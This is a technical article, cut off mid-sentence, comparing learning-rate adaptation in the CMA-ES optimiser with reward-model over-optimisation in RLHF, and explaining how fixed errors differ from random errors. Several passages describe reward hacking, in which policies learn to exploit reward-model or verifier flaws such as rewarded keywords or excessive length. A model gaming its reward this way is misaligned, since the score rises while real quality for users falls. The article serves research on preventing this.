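# Learning-rate control in CMA-ES and the over-optimisation of learned reward models

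## Search distributions, reward models and two kinds of error

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) optimises a function using only the function's values at chosen points. It draws candidate solutions from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them, and refits the distribution to the better ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between pairs of responses. A separate network learns to predict these choices, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that this network scores highly. Both methods repeatedly sample from a probability distribution, score the samples and shift the distribution towards the high scores.

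The loop can fail when the scores are inaccurate. In CMA-ES the common problem is noise, and one remedy is to lower the learning rate η, which scales each update, when the updates have a low signal-to-noise ratio. In RLHF the common problem is over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Limiting how fast the distribution changes helps CMA-ES with noise. Can it also prevent over-optimisation in RLHF?

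Limiting the learning rate protects against random error, which averages out over many small updates. Over-optimisation comes mainly from fixed error, which stays the same however often the reward model scores a response, so a slower search reaches the same bad responses later. Published work supports each of these claims within its own field, but combining them is an inference, since no published source seems to make the comparison directly.

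### Sampling, scoring and shifting

Suppose the task is to find the best value of a single number x, that the best value is 3, and that the search starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Four draws come out as −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. The two closest to 3 are 1.5 and 0.4, so each of them gets a weight of one half and the others get nothing. In the simplified form of CMA-ES described by Nomura, Akimoto and Ono (2024), in *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation*, the mean m then moves by

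new m = m + η Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − m).

The search distribution is a Gaussian, which here starts with mean 0 and variance 1. With η = 1 the mean moves to 0.95, and with η = 0.1 it moves only to 0.095. The variance follows the same kind of rule. The two good draws lie at an average squared distance of 1.205 from the old mean, so with η = 1 the variance grows to 1.205 and the next round searches a little more widely.

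The overall width of the search distribution is called the step size, σ. It is easy to confuse with the learning rate, but a distribution of any width can move quickly or slowly. In more than one dimension, CMA-ES also keeps a covariance matrix, which stretches the distribution along promising directions. The default number of candidates per round in d dimensions is 4 + 3 ln d, with the second term rounded down, which gives only ten candidates in ten dimensions.

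A language model is a search distribution too. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and generating text means drawing a sample. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Training adjusts a very large number of network weights instead of a mean and variance, but the cycle is the same. The policy produces several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring responses more probable.

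### From human comparisons to a policy update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses written by people. Annotators then mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer.

Those comparisons train the reward model. Usually this is a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number r. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

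P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

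In the last stage, reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses with high reward. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty, τ × KL, for distance from a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from the start of the process. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also restricts how much the policy can change in one update, whereas the penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the reference policy.

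### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples x drawn from P. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For example, if P and Q are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 1 and 0 respectively, the log ratio at x is x − ½. The average of x under P is 1, so the divergence is 0.5 nats.

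The same calculation gives d²/2 for a gap of d between the means. Because the gap is squared, the divergences of small steps can add up to much less than the divergence between the start and end points. Ten moves of 0.1 in the same direction are 0.005 nats each, or 0.05 in total, but the distribution ends up 0.5 nats from where it started. Limiting the size of each step therefore doesn't limit the total change unless something also limits the number of steps.

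For a policy, the KL divergence is an average over responses. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over a set of responses, and training removes half of them and doubles the probability of the rest, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

### Scoring the same candidate twice

A simple test separates the two kinds of error: score the same candidate again and see whether the error changes. Write the score on occasion k as

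score = true quality + b(y) + eₖ.

The fixed error b(y) depends only on the candidate y. The random error eₖ has mean zero and is drawn afresh each time y is scored. Averaging a hundred scores of the same candidate reduces the typical size of the random error tenfold but does not change b(y).

The test detects random error, which makes the two scores disagree. It cannot detect an error that shifts both scores by the same amount, and only an outside measure of quality can reveal one. A reward model in ordinary use is a fixed function that gives the same response the same score every time, so all of its error is b, which the test cannot detect.

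The closest published definitions concern verifiers, programs that check whether a model's answer is correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic error is a function of the question and the output, such as wrongly accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword. It is largely the same as fixed error. A policy can learn to produce the keyword because it is rewarded every time, whereas random errors don't favour any feature of the output for long enough to reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger can lead to plateaus or collapse.

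Liu and colleagues describe the same danger for reward models. They treat the reward model's error as a function of the response, and point out that a small average error over the training comparisons is little reassurance. Optimisation concentrates on whichever responses the model overrates, and those may be rare or absent in the human-labelled data.

### How labelling mistakes become fixed

Human annotators are inconsistent when they judge the same responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses that they had already judged three days earlier, with their first answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 34 of 46 where they had first called one response much better, and 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" presumably counted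 as a change of mind. As a rough guide, though, if each person had a stable preference and misreported it independently one time in five, two answers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

Some of this inconsistency is systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors with mean zero should not shift averages that much. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" adds a fixed error from the start but, as Ghafouri and colleagues also note, will look perfectly reliable when ratings are repeated.

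But even random labelling mistakes become fixed once a reward model has trained on them. The training data contain one recorded answer, right or wrong, and training fits the network's weights to it. The mistake is not resampled when the model later scores the policy's outputs.

Why does a large dataset not average the slips away? Partly it does. Suppose people truly prefer A to B 90% of the time and a quarter of all labels get flipped at random. The recorded preference falls to 70%, and the Bradley–Terry reward gap shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.85, but A still comes out ahead. Real error rates are less even. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, contrast a reply that books a meeting at the wrong hour, which hardly anyone would prefer, with a choice between practical help and sympathy, where annotators split. They analyse labels attached to single responses and prove that the expected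 training loss equals the loss on correct labels plus an extra term,

ρ(x) × (loss on the wrong label − loss on the right label),

averaged over examples, where ρ(x) is the chance that example x carries a wrong label. The extra term is an expected value, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Where ρ is high, the network fits the mistakes. And ρ may often be high: *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human preferences, at 38.97%.

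An experiment by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, shows fairly directly how random error can become fixed. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, flipped 25% of its preference labels, and trained five smaller reward models on the same flipped labels with different random seeds. They then generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest average score from the five models. This procedure over-optimised with the flipped labels but not with clean ones. The flips were random when they were made, but all five models then trained on the same flips, and averaging the models did not undo them.

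The labels do not account for all the error in that experiment, however. Taking the lowest of the five scores instead of the average prevented over-optimisation, so the five models must still have disagreed about the responses that caused it. Some of the error was specific to individual networks and some was common to all five. How much error remains after averaging depends on that split. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines the split and warns that models with different seeds can still share the errors that optimisation finds.

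Fixed error can arise even without labelling mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) always marked the response with the higher "gold" score as preferred, yet true reward still rose and then fell as optimisation went on. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward model failing on responses unlike those it trained on. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy optimised against its score will keep lengthening answers after this stops being true. Their study is the main evidence for blaming fixed error, but this explanation is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the cause in a separate experiment.

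### The gradient that both methods share

The remaining piece is the update. An ordinary gradient gives the direction of steepest improvement for a given change in the parameters, but the same parameter change can alter a distribution greatly or hardly at all. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.005 nats if its standard deviation is 1, and 50 nats if its standard deviation is 0.01. The natural gradient is instead based on the change in the distribution. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) shows that, for very small moves, it points in the direction that gains most for a given KL divergence. To compute it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much divergence a small change in each parameter produces.

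Information-geometric optimisation, the framework in that paper, turns this idea into a search method for any smooth family of distributions. It replaces each raw score with a weight W that depends on the candidate's rank, then follows the natural gradient of the average weight. For Gaussians, this gives the "rank-μ" update of CMA-ES, the rule that moved the mean from 0 to 0.95 above. Akimoto, Nagata and colleagues (2012) also matched the CMA-ES update to natural-gradient learning in *Theoretical Foundation for CMA-ES from Information Geometry Perspective*. Information-geometric optimisation covers a core part of CMA-ES, but not its step-size control or the "rank-one" term in its covariance update. *Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* (2024) later offered a separate interpretation of the rank-one term.

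Both CMA-ES and policy training need the gradient of an average over samples, and both get it from the same identity. Since ∇p = p ∇ln p,

∇ E[W(x)] = E[W(x) ∇ln p(x)].

Computing the right-hand side requires samples, their weights, and the gradient of their log-probability, but not the gradient of the scoring function, which may be a simulator or a person. Replacing the weight W(x) with the reward r(y) and the distribution p with the policy π gives REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and related methods were developed.

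CMA-ES and REINFORCE differ in how errors in the scores affect them. CMA-ES uses ranks, so fixed error harms it only where it changes the order of the candidates. REINFORCE uses the size of the reward, so the size of an error matters too. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless to a policy-gradient learner and that some even help.

REINFORCE also follows the ordinary gradient. For example, suppose a policy can give only a long reply or a short one, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the long reply, which has probability p. If the long reply scores 1 more than the short one, the ordinary gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 in both cases. Plain REINFORCE is therefore slower than a natural-gradient method to promote a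 rare response, good or bad, and a learning rate taken from CMA-ES does not mean the same thing for a policy trained with REINFORCE.

What does carry over is the effect of sampling. Neither method can compute the average exactly, so each estimates it from a batch, and another batch would have given another answer. Had the four draws in the first example been −0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean would have moved to 0.4 instead of 0.95, with no error in the scores at all. Every policy update contains random error of this kind, even when the reward model is perfectly repeatable. For large batches of λ samples, Nomura and colleagues write the update of the parameters θ as

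new θ = θ + η g + (η/√λ) ε,

where g is the true average direction and ε is random with mean zero. Over 1/η updates, if g barely changes, the middle terms add up to g. The random terms partly cancel and leave a typical error proportional to √(η/λ). Cutting η from 1 to 0.01 thus reduces the noise tenfold over the same distance, at the price of a hundred times as many updates. Fixed error gets no such reduction, because it is already part of g. If the reward model overrates long replies, g points towards long replies at every learning rate.

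## CMA-ES on noisy test functions: step size, population size and learning rate

A small learning rate requires more updates, so the rate should be small only while the noise justifies them. Nomura and colleagues built LRA-CMA-ES, a version of CMA-ES that adjusts the learning rate during the run. It performs well on noisy standard test functions, provided the noise has mean zero.

### One round of CMA-ES

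Besides the mean m, the step size σ and the covariance matrix C, CMA-ES keeps two running averages of past moves, called evolution paths. Each round starts by drawing λ candidates:

xᵢ = m + σ yᵢ, with yᵢ = √C zᵢ,

where each zᵢ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

The algorithm then evaluates and sorts the candidates and assigns weights only to the better half, with larger weights for better candidates. The weight for the i-th best is usually proportional to ln((λ + 1)/2) − ln i. With ten candidates, the best five get weights of 0.46, 0.27, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.03. The mean moves by σ times the weighted average of the selected yᵢ.

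The first evolution path, p, controls the step size. It averages recent moves of the mean, measured in units of the search distribution:

new p = (1 − c_σ) p + √(c_σ(2 − c_σ) μ_w) Σ wᵢ zᵢ.

Here c_σ sets how quickly old moves fade, and μ_w = 1/Σwᵢ² is the effective number of selected candidates, about 3.2 for the weights above. The square root is there so that, if the ranking were pure chance, p would have the same average length L as a standard normal vector. In ten dimensions L is about 3.08. CMA-ES compares the actual length with L:

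new σ = σ exp((c_σ/d_σ)(‖p‖/L − 1)),

where d_σ is a damping constant.

Cumulative step-size adaptation raises the step size σ when the path is longer than it would be under random ranking, and lowers σ when the path is shorter. For example, when c_σ is 0.3 and all moves have the same length and direction, the path grows to 2.4 times its length under random ranking. σ then rises, because fewer, larger steps would have covered the same ground. If each move instead reverses the one before, the path shrinks to 0.42 times its length under random ranking and σ falls. Moves at right angles to one another leave σ unchanged.

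Finally, CMA-ES updates C. The rank-μ term moves C towards the spread of the selected candidates, and the rank-one term stretches it along the second evolution path, which records the direction the mean has been moving.

### Why noise stops the search short of the optimum

The standard test case is the noisy sphere function,

f(x) = x₁² + … + x_d² + s × (a standard normal random number).

The true value is R², the squared distance from the optimum at zero, and every evaluation adds fresh noise of standard deviation s.

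Suppose s = 1 and one of two candidates is 10% closer to the optimum. At distances 10 and 9, their true values differ by 19, and noise almost never reverses their order. At distances 0.1 and 0.09, the difference is 0.0019, so the closer candidate wins only 50.05% of comparisons. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, ran CMA-ES 100 times on the ten-dimensional function at each of several noise strengths between 0.0001 and 1. All the runs progressed equally fast at first, then stalled. Under stronger noise, they stalled earlier and farther from the optimum.

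What determines the distance? Every move of the mean has a useful part, towards the optimum, and a random sideways part, which takes the mean farther away. For a simpler strategy that averages the best μ of λ candidates with equal weights, Kruisselbrink quotes a progress formula from earlier work by Arnold and Beyer. In many dimensions it is approximately

progress = c σ*² / √(σ*² + s*²) − σ*²/(2μ).

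Progress is measured in units of R/d, where R is the remaining distance to the optimum. Relative to that distance, the step size is σ* = σd/R and the noise is s* = sd/(2R²). The coefficient c is the selected candidates' average lead over the mean of all candidates, which is 0.74 standard deviations for the best five of ten normal draws.

The first term is the gain from selection, which noise reduces. The second is the loss from sideways movement, which shrinks as μ grows because the sideways parts of different candidates' steps partly cancel. A step size that is too large can make progress negative even without noise. *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (2024) finds that if the step size adapts slowly enough, it settles just below the value at which progress would reach zero.

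As R shrinks, s* grows in proportion to 1/R², and progress stops when σ*² + s*² = (2μc)². For small steps, this gives the residual distance stated by Beyer and Arnold (2003), in *The Steady State Behavior of (µ/µI, λ)-ES on Ellipsoidal Fitness Models*:

R∞ = √(s d / (4 μ c)).

With d = 10, s = 1, μ = 5 and λ = 10, the formula gives √(10/14.8) = 0.82. The search stalls at an average true value of about 0.68, although the optimum is 0. The formula is a large-d approximation for equal weights, so it is only a rough guide for CMA-ES in ten dimensions.

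Beyer and Arnold extended the analysis from spheres to ellipsoids and predicted that the average final error, sd/(4μc), would not depend on the ellipsoid's shape. Simulations on three ellipsoids in 30 and 100 dimensions agreed well with this prediction. In those simulations, each candidate carried its own step size, which survived if the candidate did. With cumulative adaptation, the search ended with a much larger error because σ kept shrinking when it should have stayed nearly constant. Successive moves at right angles to each other indicate a good step size on a noise-free sphere, but not on a noisy one. A lower limit on σ prevented it from shrinking too far, but the right limit was hard to choose and having one slowed the approach to the optimum.

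The collapse doesn't always happen. In Kruisselbrink's CMA-ES runs on the noisy sphere, which lasted about a thousand rounds, σ levelled off and then wandered. Beyer and Arnold saw the worst case on a strongly stretched ellipsoid, over tens of thousands of rounds and without covariance adaptation.

### Larger populations and repeated evaluation

According to the residual-distance formula, reducing s or increasing μ should shrink the residual distance. Averaging k evaluations of each candidate divides s by √k, so it divides the distance by only the fourth root of k. Increasing μ and λ together by a factor of k divides the distance by about √k.

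Suppose the budget in the example rises from 10 to 40 evaluations per round. Evaluating each of ten candidates four times reduces the distance from 0.82 to 0.58, while evaluating 40 candidates once each and averaging the best 20 reduces it to about 0.40. This fits earlier results, summarised by Hellwig and Beyer (2018) in *On the steady state analysis of covariance matrix self-adaptation evolution strategies*, that larger populations work better than repeated evaluation for this family of strategies on quadratic functions. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) finds a similar benefit from larger populations in simulations of a different strategy, which replaces one candidate at a time. Strong noise cut the progress of small populations by several orders of magnitude, and the best population size rose with the noise.

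Both remedies need many more evaluations near the optimum. Kruisselbrink shows that the number of evaluations per candidate must grow as 1/R⁴, where R is the distance to the optimum, for the search to keep progressing. Differences in true value shrink with R², and averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of evaluations, so halving the distance takes sixteen times as many evaluations per candidate. Using that many from the first round would be wasteful, because the noise hardly matters then.

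Several methods therefore adjust the number of evaluations per iteration during the run. Uncertainty-handling CMA-ES (UH-CMA-ES) evaluates some candidates twice and increases the number of evaluations if their ranks change too much. Hellwig and Beyer consider this too pessimistic, because averaging over the selected candidates lets the search progress despite many rank changes. They analyse a method that enlarges the population when noise becomes strong. PSA-CMA-ES also changes the population size, aiming to keep the accuracy of the estimated natural gradient constant.

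*CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (Uchida, Nishihara and Shirakawa, 2024) returns to repeated evaluation. Its method splits the evaluations of each candidate into two halves, calculates an update from each half, and increases the number of evaluations if the two updates correlate too weakly.

Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, instead derive the number of evaluations per candidate, M, from theory. They show that the expected improvement in one round is at least P − Q/M, where P depends on the slope and curvature of the function and Q is proportional to the noise variance. The bound on improvement per evaluation is highest at M = 2Q/P. At that point, noise still reduces the guaranteed improvement from P to P/2, but using more evaluations to reduce the noise further would lower the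 bound per evaluation.

In physical experiments, the equivalent choice is how long to measure each candidate. *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (2026) increased the measurement time per candidate as the search converged. On four simulated cost landscapes, this was as reliable as a range of fixed measurement times and took less time overall.

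### Trading population size against learning rate

A lower learning rate is a third remedy, and it turns out to be closely related to a larger population. The last section gave the update as a true average direction g multiplied by η, plus random error multiplied by η/√λ. Nomura and colleagues treat a long series of such updates as a continuous path in which each update takes up an amount of time η. The path follows the stochastic differential equation

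dθ = g(θ) dt + √(η/λ) B(θ) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and B describes the size and direction of the sampling error. The time step absorbs the η in front of g. What is left of η and λ appears only as the ratio η/λ, so dividing the learning rate by ten has the same effect on the path as multiplying the population by ten.

Both settings also use the same number of evaluations. One unit of time takes 100, either as ten updates with ten candidates and η = 0.1 or as one update with 100 candidates and η = 1. The two settings match only approximately in practice, because the equation assumes a large λ and a small η and leaves out step-size control.

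The residual distance shows the same exchange. Beyer and Arnold's model has no learning rate, but one is easy to add. Multiplying every move by η multiplies the gain from selection by η and the sideways loss by η². Setting the two equal gives

R∞ = √(η s d / (4 μ c)),

so a learning rate of 0.1 would reduce the residual distance in the example from 0.82 to 0.26, as would a tenfold increase in μ with c unchanged.

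Nomura and colleagues give practical reasons for adapting the learning rate rather than the population size, even though the two are nearly equivalent. Someone with 50 parallel processors wants 50 candidates in every round, and an adaptive population size would leave some processors idle in some rounds. A fixed population also produces updates at regular intervals, which makes it easier to decide when to stop.

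### How LRA-CMA-ES sets the learning rate

LRA-CMA-ES computes an ordinary CMA-ES update but applies only part of it. If the update would change the mean by Δ_m and the full covariance matrix Σ = σ²C by Δ_Σ, LRA-CMA-ES changes them by η_m Δ_m and η_Σ Δ_Σ. It adapts the learning rates η_m and η_Σ separately but by the same rule, so η can stand for either.

The rule depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of the proposals,

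SNR = ‖E[Δ]‖² / (E‖Δ‖² − ‖E[Δ]‖²).

The numerator is the squared length of the average proposal. The denominator is the variance of the proposals around that average. All lengths are in the Fisher metric, which is based on the Fisher information matrix. For the mean, this amounts to dividing each move by the current width of the distribution. For the covariance, length depends on relative change, so a fall in variance from 100 to 50 has the same length as a fall from 50 to 25.

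Neither expectation is known, so the method estimates both with moving averages. Writing Δ for a proposal in Fisher units, it updates a vector 𝓔 and a number 𝓥 in every round:

new 𝓔 = (1 − β) 𝓔 + β Δ,
new 𝓥 = (1 − β) 𝓥 + β ‖Δ‖².

Random errors in 𝓔 largely cancel, but a fraction β/(2 − β) of their variance remains. That is about 5% for β = 0.1. The estimate subtracts a correction for this:

estimated SNR = (‖𝓔‖² − β/(2 − β) × 𝓥) / (𝓥 − ‖𝓔‖²).

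For example, suppose the average proposal has squared length 0.2 and the variance around it is 2, so the true SNR is 0.1. On average, ‖𝓔‖² is then 0.305 and 𝓥 is 2.2. Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.16. With the correction, the numerator is 0.19 and the denominator is 1.89, which gives the correct value of 0.1.

LRA-CMA-ES adjusts the learning rate η to try to keep the SNR equal to αη, with α = 1.4. Over 1/η updates, as the last section showed, the signals add up to one full average proposal, while the noise variance is only η times that of one proposal. The SNR of those updates together is therefore SNR/η, which the rule keeps at 1.4 however noisy the single updates are. At an SNR of 0.1, the learning rate is about 0.07, which spreads one full update over about 14 rounds.

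The learning rate moves towards its target gradually:

new η = η exp(min(γη, β) × clip(SNR/(αη) − 1)),

where "clip" limits the value to between −1 and 1, and a final step caps η at 1. If η is 0.5 and the estimated SNR is 0.1, then SNR/(αη) is 0.14, the bracket is −0.86, and with γ = 0.1 the learning rate falls by about 4% to 0.48. The factor γη ensures that η changes by at most about 10% over 1/η updates. As a result, the learning rate for the mean needs at least 90 or so rounds to fall from 1 to 0.1.

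The step size then needs a correction. On idealised quadratic functions, the best σ is proportional to 1/η_m, so after each change in η_m the method sets

new σ = σ × (old η_m / new η_m).

Halving the learning rate doubles the step size. So when the signal is weak and LRA-CMA-ES lowers the learning rate, it also samples more widely. The wider sampling makes the true differences between candidates larger relative to the noise.

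Based on preliminary experiments, Nomura and colleagues set α to 1.4, γ to 0.1, and β to 0.1 for the mean and 0.03 for the covariance. Performance was more sensitive to α and the covariance's β than to the other settings. A smaller α allows a higher learning rate and sped up the search on the sphere function. Very large values of α or too large a β for the covariance caused failures on functions with many local optima. Too small a β for the covariance slowed the search.

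### Why the best learning rate is roughly proportional to the SNR

Is holding the SNR at αη also a good choice for speed? Let J(θ) be the expected function value under the search distribution, to be minimised, and let Δ be a noisy but unbiased estimate of its natural gradient. The update subtracts ηΔ from θ. Expanding J to second order and averaging over the noise gives

expected improvement ≈ η S − ½ η² (S_H + N_H).

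S is the squared Fisher length of the true natural gradient. S_H is its squared length weighted by the curvature of J, and N_H is the variance of Δ weighted in the same way. The benefit grows with η and the damage with η², and noise appears only in the damage. The expression is largest at

η = S / (S_H + N_H).

Now suppose the curvature is a constant multiple k of the Fisher matrix. Then S_H = kS and N_H = kN, where N is the noise variance in Fisher units, and

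best η = (1/k) × S/(S + N) = (1/k) × SNR/(1 + SNR).

For a small SNR this is nearly SNR/k, so the best learning rate is proportional to the SNR, as in the rule SNR = αη. SNR/k is 10% too high at an SNR of 0.1 and twice the correct value at an SNR of 1.

The assumption about curvature is the weak point. Nomura and colleagues say it holds to some extent for the mean once CMA-ES has learned the shape of a quadratic function, but not for the covariance. The assumption of a small SNR is safer. Their trial runs in 30 dimensions mostly gave SNR estimates below 1, and their formula for a noise-free, high-dimensional sphere gives an SNR of about 0.44 for ten dimensions and ten default-weighted candidates.

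The rule can also lower the learning rate unnecessarily. At the SNR of 0.44, it sets the mean's learning rate to about 0.3, though the function has no noise and the default rate of 1 works well. It lowers the rate because sampling only ten candidates produces scatter even without noise.

### Results on the test functions

Nomura and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 or 10⁶ (a standard deviation of 1 or 1,000) to ten-dimensional test functions. They compared LRA-CMA-ES with fixed learning rates of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, running 20 trials of up to 10⁸ evaluations with the default population size of ten. They counted how many of 30 target values, spaced from 10⁶ down to 10⁻³, the noise-free function value at the mean of the search distribution reached at any point.

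The extended residual-distance formula gives a rough prediction for the sphere function, where the search starts at a true value of 90.

| Fixed learning rate | Predicted average true value at the stall, noise s.d. 1 | Predicted average true value at the stall, noise s.d. 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 680 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 68 |
| 0.01 | 0.0068 | 6.8 |

Under strong noise, CMA-ES with the default learning rate should end up farther from the optimum than it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, it should do much better but still stall far from the optimum.

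The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Under weak noise, runs with small fixed rates reached every target, while those with large rates stalled early. Runs could reach the lowest target, 0.001, despite a predicted average of 0.0068, because the true value fluctuates around its average and the measure counts the first time a run reaches a target. LRA-CMA-ES did about as well as the small fixed rates without any tuning. Under strong noise, even runs with small fixed rates stopped improving, while LRA-CMA-ES continued to improve. Its learning rates behaved as in noise-free runs until the function value reached the scale of the noise, and then fell.

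By the same formula, averaging out the strong noise at a true value of 0.001 would require a learning rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. At ten evaluations per update, one unit of time would then take nearly seven million evaluations. Adapting the learning rate controls when this averaging happens, but doesn't reduce the number of evaluations it needs.

The method also helps on some noise-free functions with many local optima, such as the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular ripples. Sampling error can trap a fast search in one of the dips, whereas a slow, wide search averages over them. With the default population, LRA-CMA-ES solved the Rastrigin function in all 30 trials per setting in 10 to 40 dimensions, while large fixed learning rates often failed. The method helps only if the local optima follow an overall trend, and Nomura and colleagues warn that it may do harm where they don't.

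LRA-CMA-ES was also slower than ordinary CMA-ES on functions with a single optimum. It sharply reduced the covariance's learning rate on the Ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions, where the default rate already worked well. It also failed in several trials on the 40-dimensional Schaffer function, whose ripples become very fine near the optimum. A well-chosen small fixed rate had a fairly high success rate there, so the adaptation probably caused the failures.

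PSA-CMA-ES did better than LRA-CMA-ES on most noise-free functions, but LRA-CMA-ES did better in most noisy cases, including the strongly noisy Rastrigin function, where PSA-CMA-ES stalled. Since η and λ have such similar effects, these differences may be due more to the particular control rules than to any basic advantage of adapting one over the other. Nomura and colleagues also say that different settings could narrow the gap.

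Dinu and colleagues provide a later test by a separate group. They ran several methods on ten functions with noise variances of 1, 10 and 100, and gave each method 100 candidates per round. In 20 dimensions with 10⁷ evaluations, these shares of runs came within 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the optimum:

| Method | What it adapts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AR-CMA-ES (Dinu and colleagues) | Evaluations per candidate | 27% |
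| LRA-CMA-ES | Learning rate | 14% |
| Three-Stage CMA-ES | Evaluations per candidate, on a fixed schedule | 12% |
| UH-CMA-ES | Evaluations per candidate | 9% |
| PSA-CMA-ES | Population size | 0% |

With 10⁹ evaluations and a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷, AR-CMA-ES succeeded in about 19% of runs and UH-CMA-ES in 10%, while LRA-CMA-ES and the other methods never did. Repeated evaluation can therefore beat a lower learning rate, even though it compares poorly under the residual-distance formula. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated evaluation, because AR-CMA-ES also replaces the rank-based weights with weights based on function values. The formula also describes where a search stalls, not how fast it gets there.

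No revised version of the SNR rule in LRA-CMA-ES seems to have appeared. The re-evaluation method of Uchida and colleagues includes the LRA-CMA-ES learning-rate rule unchanged. Two papers from 2026, *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* and *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, cite LRA-CMA-ES among other ways of handling noise.

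### The assumption that noise has mean zero

Nomura and colleagues argue for a low learning rate assuming that the noise ε is added to the function value and satisfies E[ε] = 0. As the learning rate η approaches zero, random errors cancel and the search follows its average direction g. If the noise also leaves g unchanged, the search follows the same path as it would without noise.

Zero-mean noise leaves g unchanged when the weights are based on function values, but not necessarily when they are based on ranks, as in CMA-ES. Uchida and colleagues prove that the true optimum still has the highest expected weight under additive Gaussian noise of constant strength, but that this can fail under multiplicative noise, which grows with the function value.

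For example, suppose lower scores are better, and candidates A and B have true values 1 and 2. The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to the true value, 2 for A and 4 for B. A is better, but its probability of scoring below −3 is only 2.3%, compared with 10.6% for B. If only exceptionally low scores receive a large weight, B receives it more often. Ranking therefore turns a difference in variance into a consistent preference for the worse candidate, and a lower learning rate would preserve that preference.

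Averaging a candidate's scores before ranking reduces the variance that misleads the ranking, but averaging updates afterwards cannot. Experiments by Uchida and colleagues show that this difference can matter in practice. On ten-dimensional functions with additive noise, their method and LRA-CMA-ES performed similarly. With multiplicative noise, LRA-CMA-ES failed on the Ackley function even when the noise was weak, and the methods that re-evaluate candidates could still make progress under the strongest noise.

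A fixed error violates the condition more directly. If it favours the same wrong direction in every round, the SNR formula counts it as signal. A strong, consistent error can therefore raise the estimated SNR, and LRA-CMA-ES would then increase its learning rate.

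## Reward-model over-optimisation measured against a gold reward model

The noisy sphere function has a known true value at every point, so an experimenter can see exactly where a search stalls. There is no such formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer, and paying people to judge answers throughout training is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. Treating its score as the true reward, they could measure how that reward rose and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

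### A large reward model as the standard of truth

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI system trained with RLHF. For each prompt, a language model wrote two responses, and the gold scores determined which counted as better. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 such comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against one proxy at a time and used the gold scores only to measure the outcome.

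They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the network's weights alone but still changes the distribution of responses. The standard formula for the change is

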